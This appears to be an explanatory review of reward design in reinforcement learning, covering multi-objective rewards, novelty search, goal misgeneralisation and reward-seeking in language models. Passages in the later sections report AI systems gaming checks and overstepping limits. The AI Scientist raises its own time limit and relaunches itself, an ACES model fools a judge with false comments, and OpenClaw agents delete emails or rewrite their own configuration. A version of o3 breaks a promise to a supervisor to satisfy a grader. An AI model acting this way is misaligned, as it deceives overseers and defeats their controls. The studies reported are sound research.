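Vamplew and his co-authors argue that evolution produced vector rewards, as one would expect if they are useful. Animals have separate drives for food, water, social contact and sex, and they avoid pain. They must respond to pain immediately but can tolerate hunger for hours or days. Even for salt, they have several signals, from taste receptors, the gut and detectors that monitor the blood.

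A defender of the scalar might point to dopamine, a chemical that brain cells release when something good happens. Neuroscientists generally interpret its rapid signals as a prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. In reinforcement learning, this error is

δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*),

where *r* is the reward just received, *V*(*s*) is the return expected before the event and *V*(*s*′) is the return expected after it. A fully expected reward produces no error and no burst of dopamine. Vamplew and his co-authors conclude that dopamine isn't a measure of total reward, and that evolution has wired the signal to serve many objectives. They accept that the brain may compare options in a common currency, but note that the exchange rate changes. Food is worth more to a hungry animal.

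A scalar reward can also change with the animal's state, which makes this last point weaker than it looks. Food could earn 10 points when the animal is hungry and 1 when it is full. Separate values let the animal adapt faster when its needs change. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) models an animal that learns separate values for food and water and weights them by its current needs. Suppose one path has a food value of 10 and another has a water value of 6. A hungry animal with weights of 1 for food and 0.2 for water compares 10 with 1.2 and takes the first path. If it becomes thirsty and the weights swap, it compares 2 with 6 and takes the second path without learning anything new.

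The model predicts that individual dopamine neurons respond more to errors about some kinds of reward than others. The recordings in *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* show large differences between neurons and suggest that different brain regions receive specialised signals. But neurons can differ without representing separate objectives. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* also describes varied dopamine signals, but concludes that this variety doesn't challenge the role of prediction errors in maximising reward.

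A more serious reply is that evolution selected for a single quantity, reproductive fitness, and still produced all these drives. Vamplew and his co-authors raise this possibility themselves. They agree that an artificial agent with a scalar reward might develop internal rewards, but it would have to modify its own internal structure to do so. They think it more practical for designers to supply the separate rewards directly.

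The reply does show that selection on one quantity can produce general intelligence. However, animals don't receive fitness as a reward. Evolution selected for fitness over many generations, while each animal learned from hunger and pain during its own life. Satinder Singh, who later co-wrote "Reward is enough", studied this distinction with Lewis and Barto in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). They asked which reward a designer should give a learner to achieve a separate measure of success, and found that many other rewards worked better than rewarding success directly, even in simple problems. The biological evidence is therefore compatible with judging agents by a scalar, but it favours giving each agent a richer signal to learn from. It doesn't show that an agent learning from a scalar couldn't become intelligent.

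### Safety and the choice of utility function

Vamplew and his co-authors' strongest objection to "Reward is enough" is about safety. They compare the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligence that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. They want designers to give such an agent further objectives for safety, law and ethics. They admit that a superintelligent system might deceive its overseers or behave in ways too complex for people to understand, and that multiple objectives wouldn't necessarily keep it manageable. But they still think oversight is worth attempting and that separate objectives would make it easier.

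This leaves Byrnes's objection largely unanswered. If a capable agent can exploit a measurement of its user's health, it may be able to exploit a measurement of safety too. *LEMUR* (2026) makes a related criticism of existing multi-objective methods, which typically assume that someone has already specified a good reward for every objective. It proposes learning a separate reward model for each objective from several teachers' preferences, although a reward model is also a proxy.

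Somebody must also choose the utility function. Multi-policy learning lets people postpone this choice until they can see the consequences, which is better than guessing at weights before training, but it doesn't tell them what to choose. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that writing one function for everyone an AI system affects would be very difficult, and that the result might reflect average preferences and neglect minorities. People could vote on the finished policies instead, but this takes time and has the familiar problems of voting systems.

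Another option is to treat each person or group as a separate objective and give extra weight to whoever does worst. One such rule sorts the scores from lowest to highest, multiplies them by decreasing weights, such as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and adds the results. Suppose one delivery plan gives three neighbourhoods scores of 1, 6 and 9, and another gives them 4, 5 and 5. The first plan has the higher total, 16 against 14, but the second ranks higher under the rule, with 4.4 against 3.3. Different weights could reverse this ranking, so people who disagree about the plans can also disagree about which weights to use.

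Giving each group its own objective also makes the vector longer. Vamplew and Foale (2024) report that most existing algorithms are efficient only with a few objectives, and that most research uses two to four. One widely used theory of human values includes ten values, and a city has far more than ten groups of residents.

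## The case for searching for variety without a fixed goal

Scalar and multi-objective training both begin by stating what the agent should achieve. Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, computer scientists who worked together on artificial evolution, argue that starting with a goal is often a mistake for hard problems, because rewarding progress toward the goal can lead a search away from it. They made this argument in two papers in 2011 and in a popular book, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015).

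Their argument is about how to find a good policy, not what makes a policy good. They agree that a robot succeeds when it reaches the end of a maze, but deny that rewarding it for getting closer is always the best way to get it there. This gives a reason to doubt the weakest part of the reward-is-enough hypothesis, the conjecture that a powerful learner would find the policies that earn the most reward.

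### Deceptive objectives

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compare the problem with searching for a fixed goal to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when people try to pull their fingers out. People have to push their fingers further in before they can escape, so a score that rewarded pulling would penalise the necessary first step.

Lehman and Stanley call a problem "deceptive" if a reasonable search that follows the objective is unlikely to reach the goal in a reasonable time. For example, designers might reward a two-legged robot for the distance it travels. At first, every robot falls over, and the one that falls furthest forward scores best, so the search refines falling forward. A robot that swings its legs rhythmically but topples on the spot scores worse, although walking requires that rhythm. Lehman and Stanley call intermediate discoveries such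 as this rhythm "stepping stones".

Deception is a different problem from specification gaming. In CoastRunners, the agent learned to earn a high reward, but the reward was wrong. The walking robot's reward may be exactly what its designers want, yet the search gets stuck at a local optimum, a policy that any small change makes worse. Designers can sometimes help by rewarding intermediate steps, but they need to know what those steps are, which is harder for more ambitious goals. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, suggest that searching for fixed objectives may limit what machine learning as a whole can achieve.

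### How novelty search works

Their alternative, novelty search, is a form of artificial evolution. An evolutionary program tests a population of policies, gives each a score, and makes slightly altered copies of the best ones. The score usually measures progress toward a goal. In novelty search, it measures how much a policy's behaviour differs from what the program has already seen:

1. The designers choose a few numbers to describe a behaviour. For a robot in a maze, these could be the coordinates of the place where it stops.
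2. The program runs each new policy and records its numbers.
3. It finds the *k* most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier discoveries. The novelty score is the average distance to them.
4. If the score is above a threshold, the program adds the behaviour to the archive.
5. The policies with the highest novelty scores become the parents of the next ones.

For a behaviour *x* with nearest neighbours μ<sub>1</sub> to μ<sub>k</sub>, the score is

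ρ(*x*) = [dist(*x*, μ<sub>1</sub>) + … + dist(*x*, μ<sub>k</sub>)] / *k*.

Suppose a maze has its goal at (10, 6). Earlier robots stopped at (2, 2), near the start, and at (9, 3), (9, 4) and (10, 4), in a dead end close to the goal. The table shows scores for two new robots, calculated from the squared distances to their two nearest neighbours.

| Robot | Stops at | Distance to goal | Novelty score |
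|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 3) | 3 | (1 + 1) / 2 = 1 |
| B | (5, 2) | 6.4 | (9 + 17) / 2 = 13 |

A search for the goal would favour A, which has entered the same dead end as its predecessors, whereas novelty search favours B, which may have found the corridor around it.

Novelty search collects diverse behaviours, but it still uses a single reward signal, giving each policy one score and favouring higher scores. The score measures novelty rather than progress, so it falls for any given behaviour as similar ones accumulate. The program checks whether a robot has reached the goal only to determine when to stop.

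Lehman and Stanley argue that a search for novelty need not wander forever, because a task usually allows far fewer behaviours than there are possible networks. Thousands of different networks may drive a robot into the same corner, but only the first few receive high novelty scores. Once robots have stopped in all the easy places, a new one can score well only by getting around obstacles.

### The maze experiment

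Lehman and Stanley tested this on a simulated robot in two mazes with dead ends near the goal. In the harder maze, the robot had to move well away from the goal before it could reach it. They used NEAT, an evolutionary method that starts with small neural networks and gradually adds neurons and connections, and compared three scoring rules: novelty, how close the robot ended to the goal, and a random number. Each evolutionary run could test up to 250,000 policies.

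| Scoring rule | Medium maze, runs solved | Hard maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 tests on average, compared with 56,334 for a search that rewarded closeness to the goal. In the hard maze, rewarding closeness worked no better than scoring at random.

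The mazes were designed to be deceptive, so these results don't show how common deception is. The way behaviour was described also helped novelty search. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, robots in different parts of the maze could look identical, and novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. But it still solved the maze consistently with a much more detailed description, which listed 200 positions along the robot's path.

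A second experiment involved teaching a two-legged robot to walk, a standard problem that the researchers hadn't built to be deceptive. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that walked 4.04 metres on average in 15 seconds, against 2.88 metres when the score was based on distance. The best robot from novelty search walked 13.7 metres, and the best from the distance-based score walked 6.8 metres.

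Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is simply better. It doesn't particularly tend to refine a solution once it has found one, so they suggest using an ordinary objective for the final improvements. They cite a replication of the maze experiment in which novelty alone found solutions fastest, while novelty combined with progress toward the goal found more exact ones. The experiments are good evidence that a sensible measure of progress can mislead a search. But they used small networks, typically with fewer than a hundred connections in the novelty runs, so they don't establish that large-scale training gets stuck in the same way.

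### Fractured representations

Novelty search also found simpler networks. In the medium maze, they averaged 25 connections, compared with 67 for networks evolved to approach the goal. Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley (2025) suggest in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that searching without a fixed goal can also produce better-organised networks.

Their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images much as others breed dogs. A user saw 15 images and picked one or more as parents for the next generation. Users had no set target, so someone who noticed an egg starting to look like a teapot could breed toward a teapot. One line of descent eventually produced an image of a skull.

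A small neural network drew each image by taking the position of every pixel and giving its colour. Kumar and colleagues took the network that drew the skull and rearranged it into layers without changing what it computed. They then gave the same layout random weights, which are the strengths of its connections, and trained it to copy the skull. They used gradient descent, the standard method in AI, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The copy looked virtually identical to the original.

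Each neuron's response across all the pixels is also an image, so the researchers could see how the two networks built the skull. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and different neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the copy, the neurons produced a disorderly patchwork until the final layer, where the two sides became symmetric.

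The researchers then changed one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, some weights changed a recognisable feature, such as the height of the mouth, and one made the skull appear to wink. In the copy, changing a weight distorted the skull in ways that made no visual sense.

Kumar and colleagues call the copy's structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes the same thing separately in several places, such as once for each side of the face, and entangled because features that should be independent change together. They argue that this structure will make it harder for the network to learn or invent something related. A network that has stored symmetry once can produce a new face with a small change, whereas the copy would need separate changes to each side.

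Their main explanation is the order of discovery. Symmetric shapes appeared in the skull's ancestry long before anything resembling a skull, so the skull inherited the symmetry. Gradient descent optimized directly for the finished image. Picbreeder's algorithm, NEAT, starts with small networks, which may also have helped. But in an earlier experiment, when NEAT was used to evolve networks to match Picbreeder images, the networks came out larger than the originals, which suggests that the lack of a target mattered more. The comparison doesn't separate the lack of a target from the taste of Picbreeder's users, who may have liked symmetrical pictures. A program searching for novelty on its own might not have kept such pictures.

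Findings from three small images, the skull and two others, may also not apply to a language model trained on an enormous quantity of text. The evidence that language models have fractured representations is suggestive but indirect. OpenAI's GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but Kumar and colleagues point out that it may have learned a single method of addition or may still have several that now cover more cases. Some of the more direct evidence they cite comes from a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, in which researchers found many narrow rules about particular positions instead of the general rules of the game.

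Kumar and colleagues expected fractured representations to do the most harm at the frontiers of knowledge, where training data is scarce. Dharna and colleagues, who include Clune and Lehman, have since reported that AI has solved some important open problems autonomously, which counts against a strong version of this worry. Fractured representations may still make models less reliable or slower to learn, but they haven't prevented models trained with conventional methods from making discoveries.

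Networks may not need goal-free search to develop tidy internal patterns either. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) introduces "unified factored organizers", which push a network toward regular internal patterns while gradient descent trains it on a task. The patterns look more like those in Picbreeder networks. If this works at scale, the remedy for fractured representations would be to add a second pressure to training alongside the main objective. This is closer to what multi-objective researchers recommend than to abandoning objectives.

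### Whether searching for variety prevents gaming

A search that doesn't reward progress toward a goal can't exploit flaws in how designers measure that progress, but it can still exploit flaws in how they measure variety. Lehman and Stanley saw a simple form of this when they removed two outer walls from the hard maze. Robots could then score as novel by driving into the empty space outside, where there was always somewhere new to stop, without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search solved this maze in only 5 of 100 runs, although the search for the goal did no better, with 2 of 100.

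A system called ACES failed in a more complicated way. As Dharna and colleagues describe it, its developers wanted a varied collection of programming puzzles. They listed ten skills, such as recursion and string manipulation, and set up an archive with a place for each combination. One language model wrote a puzzle and its solution to fit a chosen combination. If the code worked, a second model decided which skills the puzzle required, and this determined the puzzle's place in the archive.

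In a test that began with only three puzzles, the first model started adding comments that listed many advanced skills the code supposedly required. The code was simple and unrelated to those skills. The second model copied the skills from the comments instead of analysing the code, so most of the archive filled up and the collection was extremely diverse by the system's own measure. The developers fixed the problem by removing the comments before the second model saw the code.

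Another search for diverse results also found ways to fool the model that judged them.

Other cases are harder to classify. Dharna and colleagues describe a search for varied ways of walking, run with the MAP-Elites algorithm, in which a six-legged robot flipped onto its back and moved quickly without using its feet. In a later experiment with a simulated humanoid, researchers described each gait by the proportion of time each foot touched the ground, and assumed that a value of zero was impossible. When they removed a rule that ended the attempt if the robot fell, it dropped to the floor and pushed itself along with its hips, holding its hands and torso in the air.

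Both robots' behavior counts as cheating if the researchers wanted walking, but as an excellent result if they wanted to know how many ways a robot can move. A search for variety makes this ambiguity more common because its designers deliberately leave open what a good result looks like.

More autonomous systems have also found ways around limits. The AI Scientist, developed by the company Sakana AI with two universities, proposes its own research ideas in machine learning, runs experiments and writes papers about them. Its developers gave each experiment two hours. When one took too long, the system edited its code to raise the limit to four hours instead of making the experiment faster. In another run, it wrote a script that kept launching itself until it crashed. These cases show that letting a system choose its own questions doesn't stop it from evading restrictions, though neither involved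 a measure of diversity.

These cases can be read as showing that a diversity measure is just another proxy. ACES was meant to produce puzzles that exercised different skills, but it measured the labels that a model attached to them. The fix was the conventional one of making the measurement more accurate. On this reading, searching for variety helps with deception but does little to solve the problem of specification.

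Dharna and colleagues collected the cases but draw a different lesson from them. They expect developers to answer each exploit with a better objective or an automated overseer, which another system will then exploit. They also agree with Stanley and Lehman that even a carefully specified fixed objective may prevent a search from finding the unexpected steps that lead to a major discovery. They therefore doubt that better objectives alone will be enough, and want systems that can "transcend our expectations without escaping our intentions".

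The two readings are compatible, though the second is a stronger argument about discovery than about safety. The maze example shows that giving up an objective can help a search succeed, but none of these cases is evidence that doing so makes the result more likely to match what people intended.

### The safety of open-ended search

Researchers call a process open-ended if it can keep producing new things indefinitely, as evolution and science do. Some people who build such systems worry about their safety. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argue that the difficulty is that designers control the outcome only indirectly. Someone who wants an accurate image classifier can reward accuracy, while someone who hopes intelligence will emerge from artificial evolution sets the conditions for survival and sees what appears. Ecoffet et al. compare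 this second role to regulating an economy rather than designing a product.

Ecoffet and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether people can steer a process that has no fixed goal. Breeders produced tame foxes in about 30 generations. But cane toads, which people released in Australia to control a pest, caused great ecological damage and had no effect on the pest. The paper offers few confident recommendations and instead proposes experiments. Researchers could copy a search partway through, continue each copy with different random choices, and see how far the results diverge. They could also test whether novelty search can find many policies for a robot without ever trying one that crashes into a wall.

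Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, argue that unpredictability is part of what makes a system open-ended. They use a definition with two conditions: for an observer who stops learning today, every output is eventually followed by one that is harder to predict, and an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting what comes next. The first condition makes the outputs novel, and the second excludes random noise.

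A safety test may therefore become less informative as the system keeps producing outputs. An inspector might estimate the expected harm from the next output and approve the system because that estimate is below a set limit. A much later output could exceed the limit, and what the inspector knew at the time of approval would be a poor guide to it. Sheth and colleagues therefore want continuous testing, human checks on which outputs the system builds upon, and limits on how far it can move from behaviour known to be safe.

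They also point out that a fixed reward gives people some basis for predicting what an agent will do, because training makes high-reward behaviour more likely. This advantage of conventional training is real but limited. OpenAI's researchers knew how CoastRunners awarded points but didn't foresee that their agent would circle in a lagoon collecting points instead of finishing the race.

Sheth and colleagues take their practical examples from OpenClaw, a widely used AI agent. In one reported case, an agent began deleting its user's emails after an instruction to ask first had dropped out of its working memory. In another, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. Sheth and colleagues present these cases as early signs of the problem. The cases are good evidence that agents can drift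 when they run for a long time or rewrite their own instructions, but weaker evidence about searching for variety, since neither agent was being rewarded for novelty.

Sheth and colleagues also claim that improving any two of a system's speed, novelty and safety must worsen the third. This is plausible when people have to check each new result, because faster and stranger output leaves them less time to understand it. But Sheth and colleagues argue for the rule mainly by example, and better automatic checks might improve safety without slowing the search. Their practical advice, which doesn't depend on the rule, is to allow more freedom in art and games than in medicine or robotics, where a failure could be irreversible.

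Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, yet people use birth control and devote their lives to art, justice and other ends that don't maximise their number of descendants. Ecoffet and colleagues think nearly everything of moral worth depends on this departure from what evolution selected for. A designer of open-ended systems might therefore hope that agents will also outgrow the pressures that produced them, whereas most safety researchers want agents to keep the objectives people give them. Ecoffet and colleagues leave open whether an agent that outgrew those pressures would be likely to care about people.

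## The view that an agent's goals differ from its reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reward changes an agent's behaviour without necessarily becoming its goal. If he is right, an agent trained on one reward may end up with several goals, and an agent trained on several rewards may end up with a goal that matches none of them.

### Reward as reinforcement

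Turner imagines an AI that learns to put rubbish in a bin while a person rewards each success by pressing a button. As the AI works, its network is mostly processing what is in front of it, so training strengthens rules such as "if there is rubbish in the centre of view, grab it". The network doesn't need to represent the button.

Even if the AI later works out what the button does and is able to seize it, Turner sees no reason why it would press the button all day, because training has never strengthened a tendency to pursue button presses. An intelligent agent that aims at tidy rooms would have a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the agent to care about the button instead of the rooms. He thinks this is also why people don't usually try to stimulate their own reward systems directly.

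Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Specification gaming alone doesn't meet this condition. The boat in CoastRunners scored highly by hitting targets, but its behaviour doesn't show whether it would have given up the targets for a higher score.

One objection is that some learning algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest return. Turner replies that these proofs don't apply to agents in the real world, which can't try every action because some actions would destroy them. Cocaine might be extremely rewarding, but that doesn't compel a person to cross the world to try it.

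Other critics say that because training selects agents that earn a lot of reward, it must select agents that want reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for agents that want anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then agents that pursue reward, the goal or red objects all do equally well. Evolution also selected for reproductive fitness without producing animals that try to maximise it.

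These replies show that reward-seeking isn't inevitable, but not that it is unlikely, because an agent that wants reward also does well in training. Turner has also narrowed his claims. He withdrew a statement that reward always strengthens the computations that came before it, and now says that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. A later note limits the essay to policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, as in the example of the robot and the mug. The writer Gwern still disagrees and holds that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target*.

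### CoinRun

The standard example of an agent learning the wrong goal from a correct reward comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave their agent a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. Reaching the coin was exactly what they wanted the agent to do, so the reward wasn't a proxy.

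The training levels varied in layout and difficulty, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's skills carried over to the new levels while its apparent goal was the wrong one.

*CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same problem, shows how little the coin affected the agent's behavior. After training on 100,000 levels, its agent picked up the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A program that chose at random between running right and jumping right picked it up in 55.50% by bumping into it.

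*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this failure from specification gaming, in which the feedback is wrong. In CoinRun, the feedback was right but fitted more than one goal, because "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every training level.

Langosco and colleagues then trained new agents on levels where the coin was sometimes placed away from the end. Placing it randomly in just 2% of the levels greatly improved the results, and doing so in more levels improved them further. The reward function stayed the same. The original levels had already been diverse, but the coin was always at the end, so the agent could not learn the difference between reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level.

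The remedy sometimes requires a larger change to training. In another experiment, a simulated mouse learned to find cheese in the top-right corner of a maze. When the researchers enlarged the area where the cheese could appear, the mouse kept using location as a guide until the area was quite large.

Agents can also ignore a reward that they can observe. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they replaced the expert with a bot that took the wrong order, the agent kept following it and received repeated negative rewards, even though its past reward was among its inputs. An agent whose goal was reward would have stopped following the bot. Nobody designed this agent to fail, but Shah and colleagues designed many of their other examples to do so, and they warn that the collection is little evidence of how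 common the problem is.

### Several goals from one reward

Turner and Quintin Pope have proposed shard theory, a theory of how human values form. A shard is an influence on a person's decisions that becomes active in certain contexts. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner then worked, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile activates the person's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke. Over time, the person comes to value the friendship. They may come to value their work or good food in the same way, and each value influences them most in situations like those where they learned it.

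If AI agents learn in a similar way, one scalar reward could leave an agent with several values. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, including Turner, looked for this in the mouse that had learned to find cheese near the top-right corner. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose at a junction between the cheese and the corner.

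Whether the mouse chose the cheese or the corner was partly predictable. Someone who always guessed "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model that used three distances, including the straight-line distance from the junction to the cheese, was right 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance helped predict the choice even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps the mouse would have to take, which suggests that seeing cheese nearby activated the goal of reaching it.

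Mini and colleagues also found that, about halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. By changing one of the 32,768 values at that point, they could often steer the mouse towards a place they chose. Moving the real cheese worked better, so the network probably had other ways of tracking it.

This is good evidence that one reward can produce more than one goal, at least in a small network. It is weaker evidence for shards, because a single rule that weighed the nearness of the cheese against the pull of the corner could produce similar behaviour. The theory is also contested as an account of people. Bose (2024), in *Shard Theory*, finds that the theory's emphasis on context fits some kinds of learning, such as conditioning, but that it leaves out top-down influences, which may make values less tied to the situations where people learned them. For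 example, someone might adopt a general principle and apply it to unfamiliar situations.

### Whether language models seek reward

Unlike the network in CoinRun, a language model has been trained on text about rewards and graders before its own reinforcement learning begins. It may therefore already produce some reasoning about reward, which reinforcement learning can strengthen. Turner acknowledged in 2022 that he had not analysed this case.

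Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), researchers from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, studied reward-seeking directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's work. In one of their examples, a user asked for an odd number, but stray text suggested that a grader would reward even ones. The model decided to ignore the user's request and satisfy the grader.

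Such transcripts are suggestive, but a model can act on a belief about the grader without mentioning it. It may also recognise a test if the prompt tells it what the grader prefers. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs through training:

1. A language model wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and academic papers, about what two parties prefer. In one set, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops.
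2. The researchers trained one copy of the model they were studying on these documents. They trained a second copy on documents that swapped the two preferences.
3. Both copies did the same coding tasks, and the researchers counted how often each used comprehensions.

If *R* is the percentage of answers with comprehensions, the gap in the grader's favour is

*R*(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − *R*(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions).

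The gap ranges from 100 points for a model that always follows the grader to −100 for one that always follows users. The documents need to describe both the grader and users, because a model that learned only about the grader's preference might assume that users shared it.

The researchers applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of its reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. They used three choices of coding style and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's advantage over all three parties grew during training. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little, so the model wasn't just becoming more responsive to authority in general. The increase was clear in short Python problems, but the evidence was mixed in some other tests.

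Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty. The other set reversed what the grader rewards and what the leaders want. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
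|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before it had seen any documents as it did after the first set, so the first set didn't make it less honest. The second set led it to believe that the grader rewarded honesty, and it then mostly kept its promise, even though this meant failing the task. This is close to Turner's definition of a reward optimiser, which prefers reward without the completed task.

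It isn't a clean test of that definition, because both sets of documents drew attention to honesty and the model may have had other reasons to keep a promise. Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking if it pleases the grader only to protect some other goal, such as avoiding changes to itself. Apollo Research reported in October 2026 that another language model, GLM-5.3, sometimes reasons about how its actions during training will shape its future behaviour, which such a strategy would require.

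To check the method, the researchers applied it to two models that the safety organisation Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. On short Python problems, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points. These results support the method, but the team had to revise its documents many times before they worked reliably, and the evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single training run.

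*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* also found that, over the course of capabilities training, a model increasingly followed hints about reward over direct instructions. A reader suggested in the post's discussion that safety training might undo this tendency or only mask it. Researchers quoted in the same discussion saw reasoning about reward increase again when they gave more capabilities training to models that had already had safety training, though they hadn't studied this in depth.

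### What this means for the choice of reward

If agents don't seek reward, designers can't predict their goals by asking what would maximise it. An agent that was rewarded for collecting pebbles might never want to build a corporation, even if that would earn more reward. Turner concludes that designers should stop looking for an objective that is safe to maximise and instead use reward to build good habits of thought.

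In that case, splitting the reward into several signals may do little to prevent goal misgeneralisation. If the CoinRun agent had received separate rewards for reaching the coin and avoiding enemies, it would still have earned the coin reward only at the right-hand end of the level. It needed to train on levels with coins in other places. Shah and colleagues found something similar in a game that gave +1 for each apple and −1 for each collision with a monster. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, learned to collect shields and kept collecting them at the expense of apples after the monsters had gone. Training on 100-step episodes with the same rewards fixed this.

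More varied training is a less promising remedy for reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly predicts what the grader wants will score well in every new situation, so training will not penalise it. Variety may even make the problem worse. Turner suggested in 2022 that an agent trained on tasks as different as solving mazes and writing sonnets might learn to pursue reward, because pursuing reward helps with every task while each specialised habit helps with only one.

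The form of the reward matters more for a reward-seeking agent, because the agent may look for flaws in it. A separate reward for honesty could help, and the fall in broken promises from 87% to 9% suggests that the effect could be large. But the agent would be honest only where it expected someone to check, and it could be wrong about what the grader would reward. OpenAI describes models that recognised a test of whether they would refuse dangerous instructions, but wrongly concluded that the grader would reward them for obeying.

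## Whether one number can express every goal

Vamplew and colleagues challenge the reward hypothesis. They accept that a scalar reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives, but argue that a weighted sum can't represent every trade-off people might want.

### What a weighted sum leaves out

Suppose a drone takes supplies to people stranded in a flood. Its designers have two objectives, the units of food and the units of water it delivers per flight. The drone can follow three policies, which are to carry only food, only water, or some of each. A mixed load is smaller in total because food and water need different containers.

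| Policy | Food | Water | Worse objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food only | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Water only | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Mixed | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the weights on food and water are *w* and 1 − *w*, the food-only load scores 10*w*, the water-only load scores 10(1 − *w*), and the mixed load scores 4*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4. Either *w* or 1 − *w* is at least 0.5, so one of the single loads always scores at least 5, and no weights make the mixed load best. The maximin rule, which makes the worse objective as good as possible, picks the mixed load because it scores 4 on its worse objective, while each single load scores 0.

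The mixed load is on the Pareto front, because neither of the other policies matches it on both objectives. But on a graph of food against water, it lies below the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10). Maximising a weighted sum finds only policies on the outer edge of the graph, and Vamplew and his co-authors point out that no set of weights gives the highest score to a policy in a dent like this one. If the mixed load were at (6, 6), it would lie beyond the line, and with equal weights it would score 6 against 5 for each of the others. Designers can therefore try hundreds of weights and still miss a whole stretch of the front.

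### Averages and single episodes

The drone could also carry only food or only water, chosen by a coin toss before each flight. On average it would deliver (5, 5), which is better than the mixed load on both objectives, but each flight would leave one objective at 0.

So it matters whether the designers apply their utility function to the averages or to each episode. If **G** is the list of returns from one episode, E stands for the average over episodes, and *u* is the utility function, the two possibilities are

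*u*(E[**G**]) and E[*u*(**G**)].

With maximin as the utility function, the coin toss scores min(5, 5) = 5 on the averages but 0 in each episode. The mixed load scores 4 either way. If every flight supplies the same camp, which can store what it receives, the averages matter and the coin toss is better. If each flight goes to a different group of people, the mixed load is better, because the coin toss leaves every group without food or without water.

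For a weighted sum, the two calculations always agree, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) argues for the per-episode calculation when an objective is to avoid harm, since good conduct in one episode doesn't undo harm in another.

A weighted sum doesn't make the coin toss the single best option either. With equal weights, delivering only food, delivering only water and tossing the coin all score 5, so training could produce an agent that delivers only food.

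### Priorities and constraints

Some goals put one objective strictly before another. A company might want its delivery robots to be as safe as possible, and to consider speed only when two policies are equally safe. A single score that gives safety a large weight approximates this goal, but if the score is 1,000 × safety + speed, a policy that is 0.05 points less safe and 100 points faster still scores higher. A larger weight reduces how much safety can be lost for a given gain in speed but doesn't eliminate the loss.

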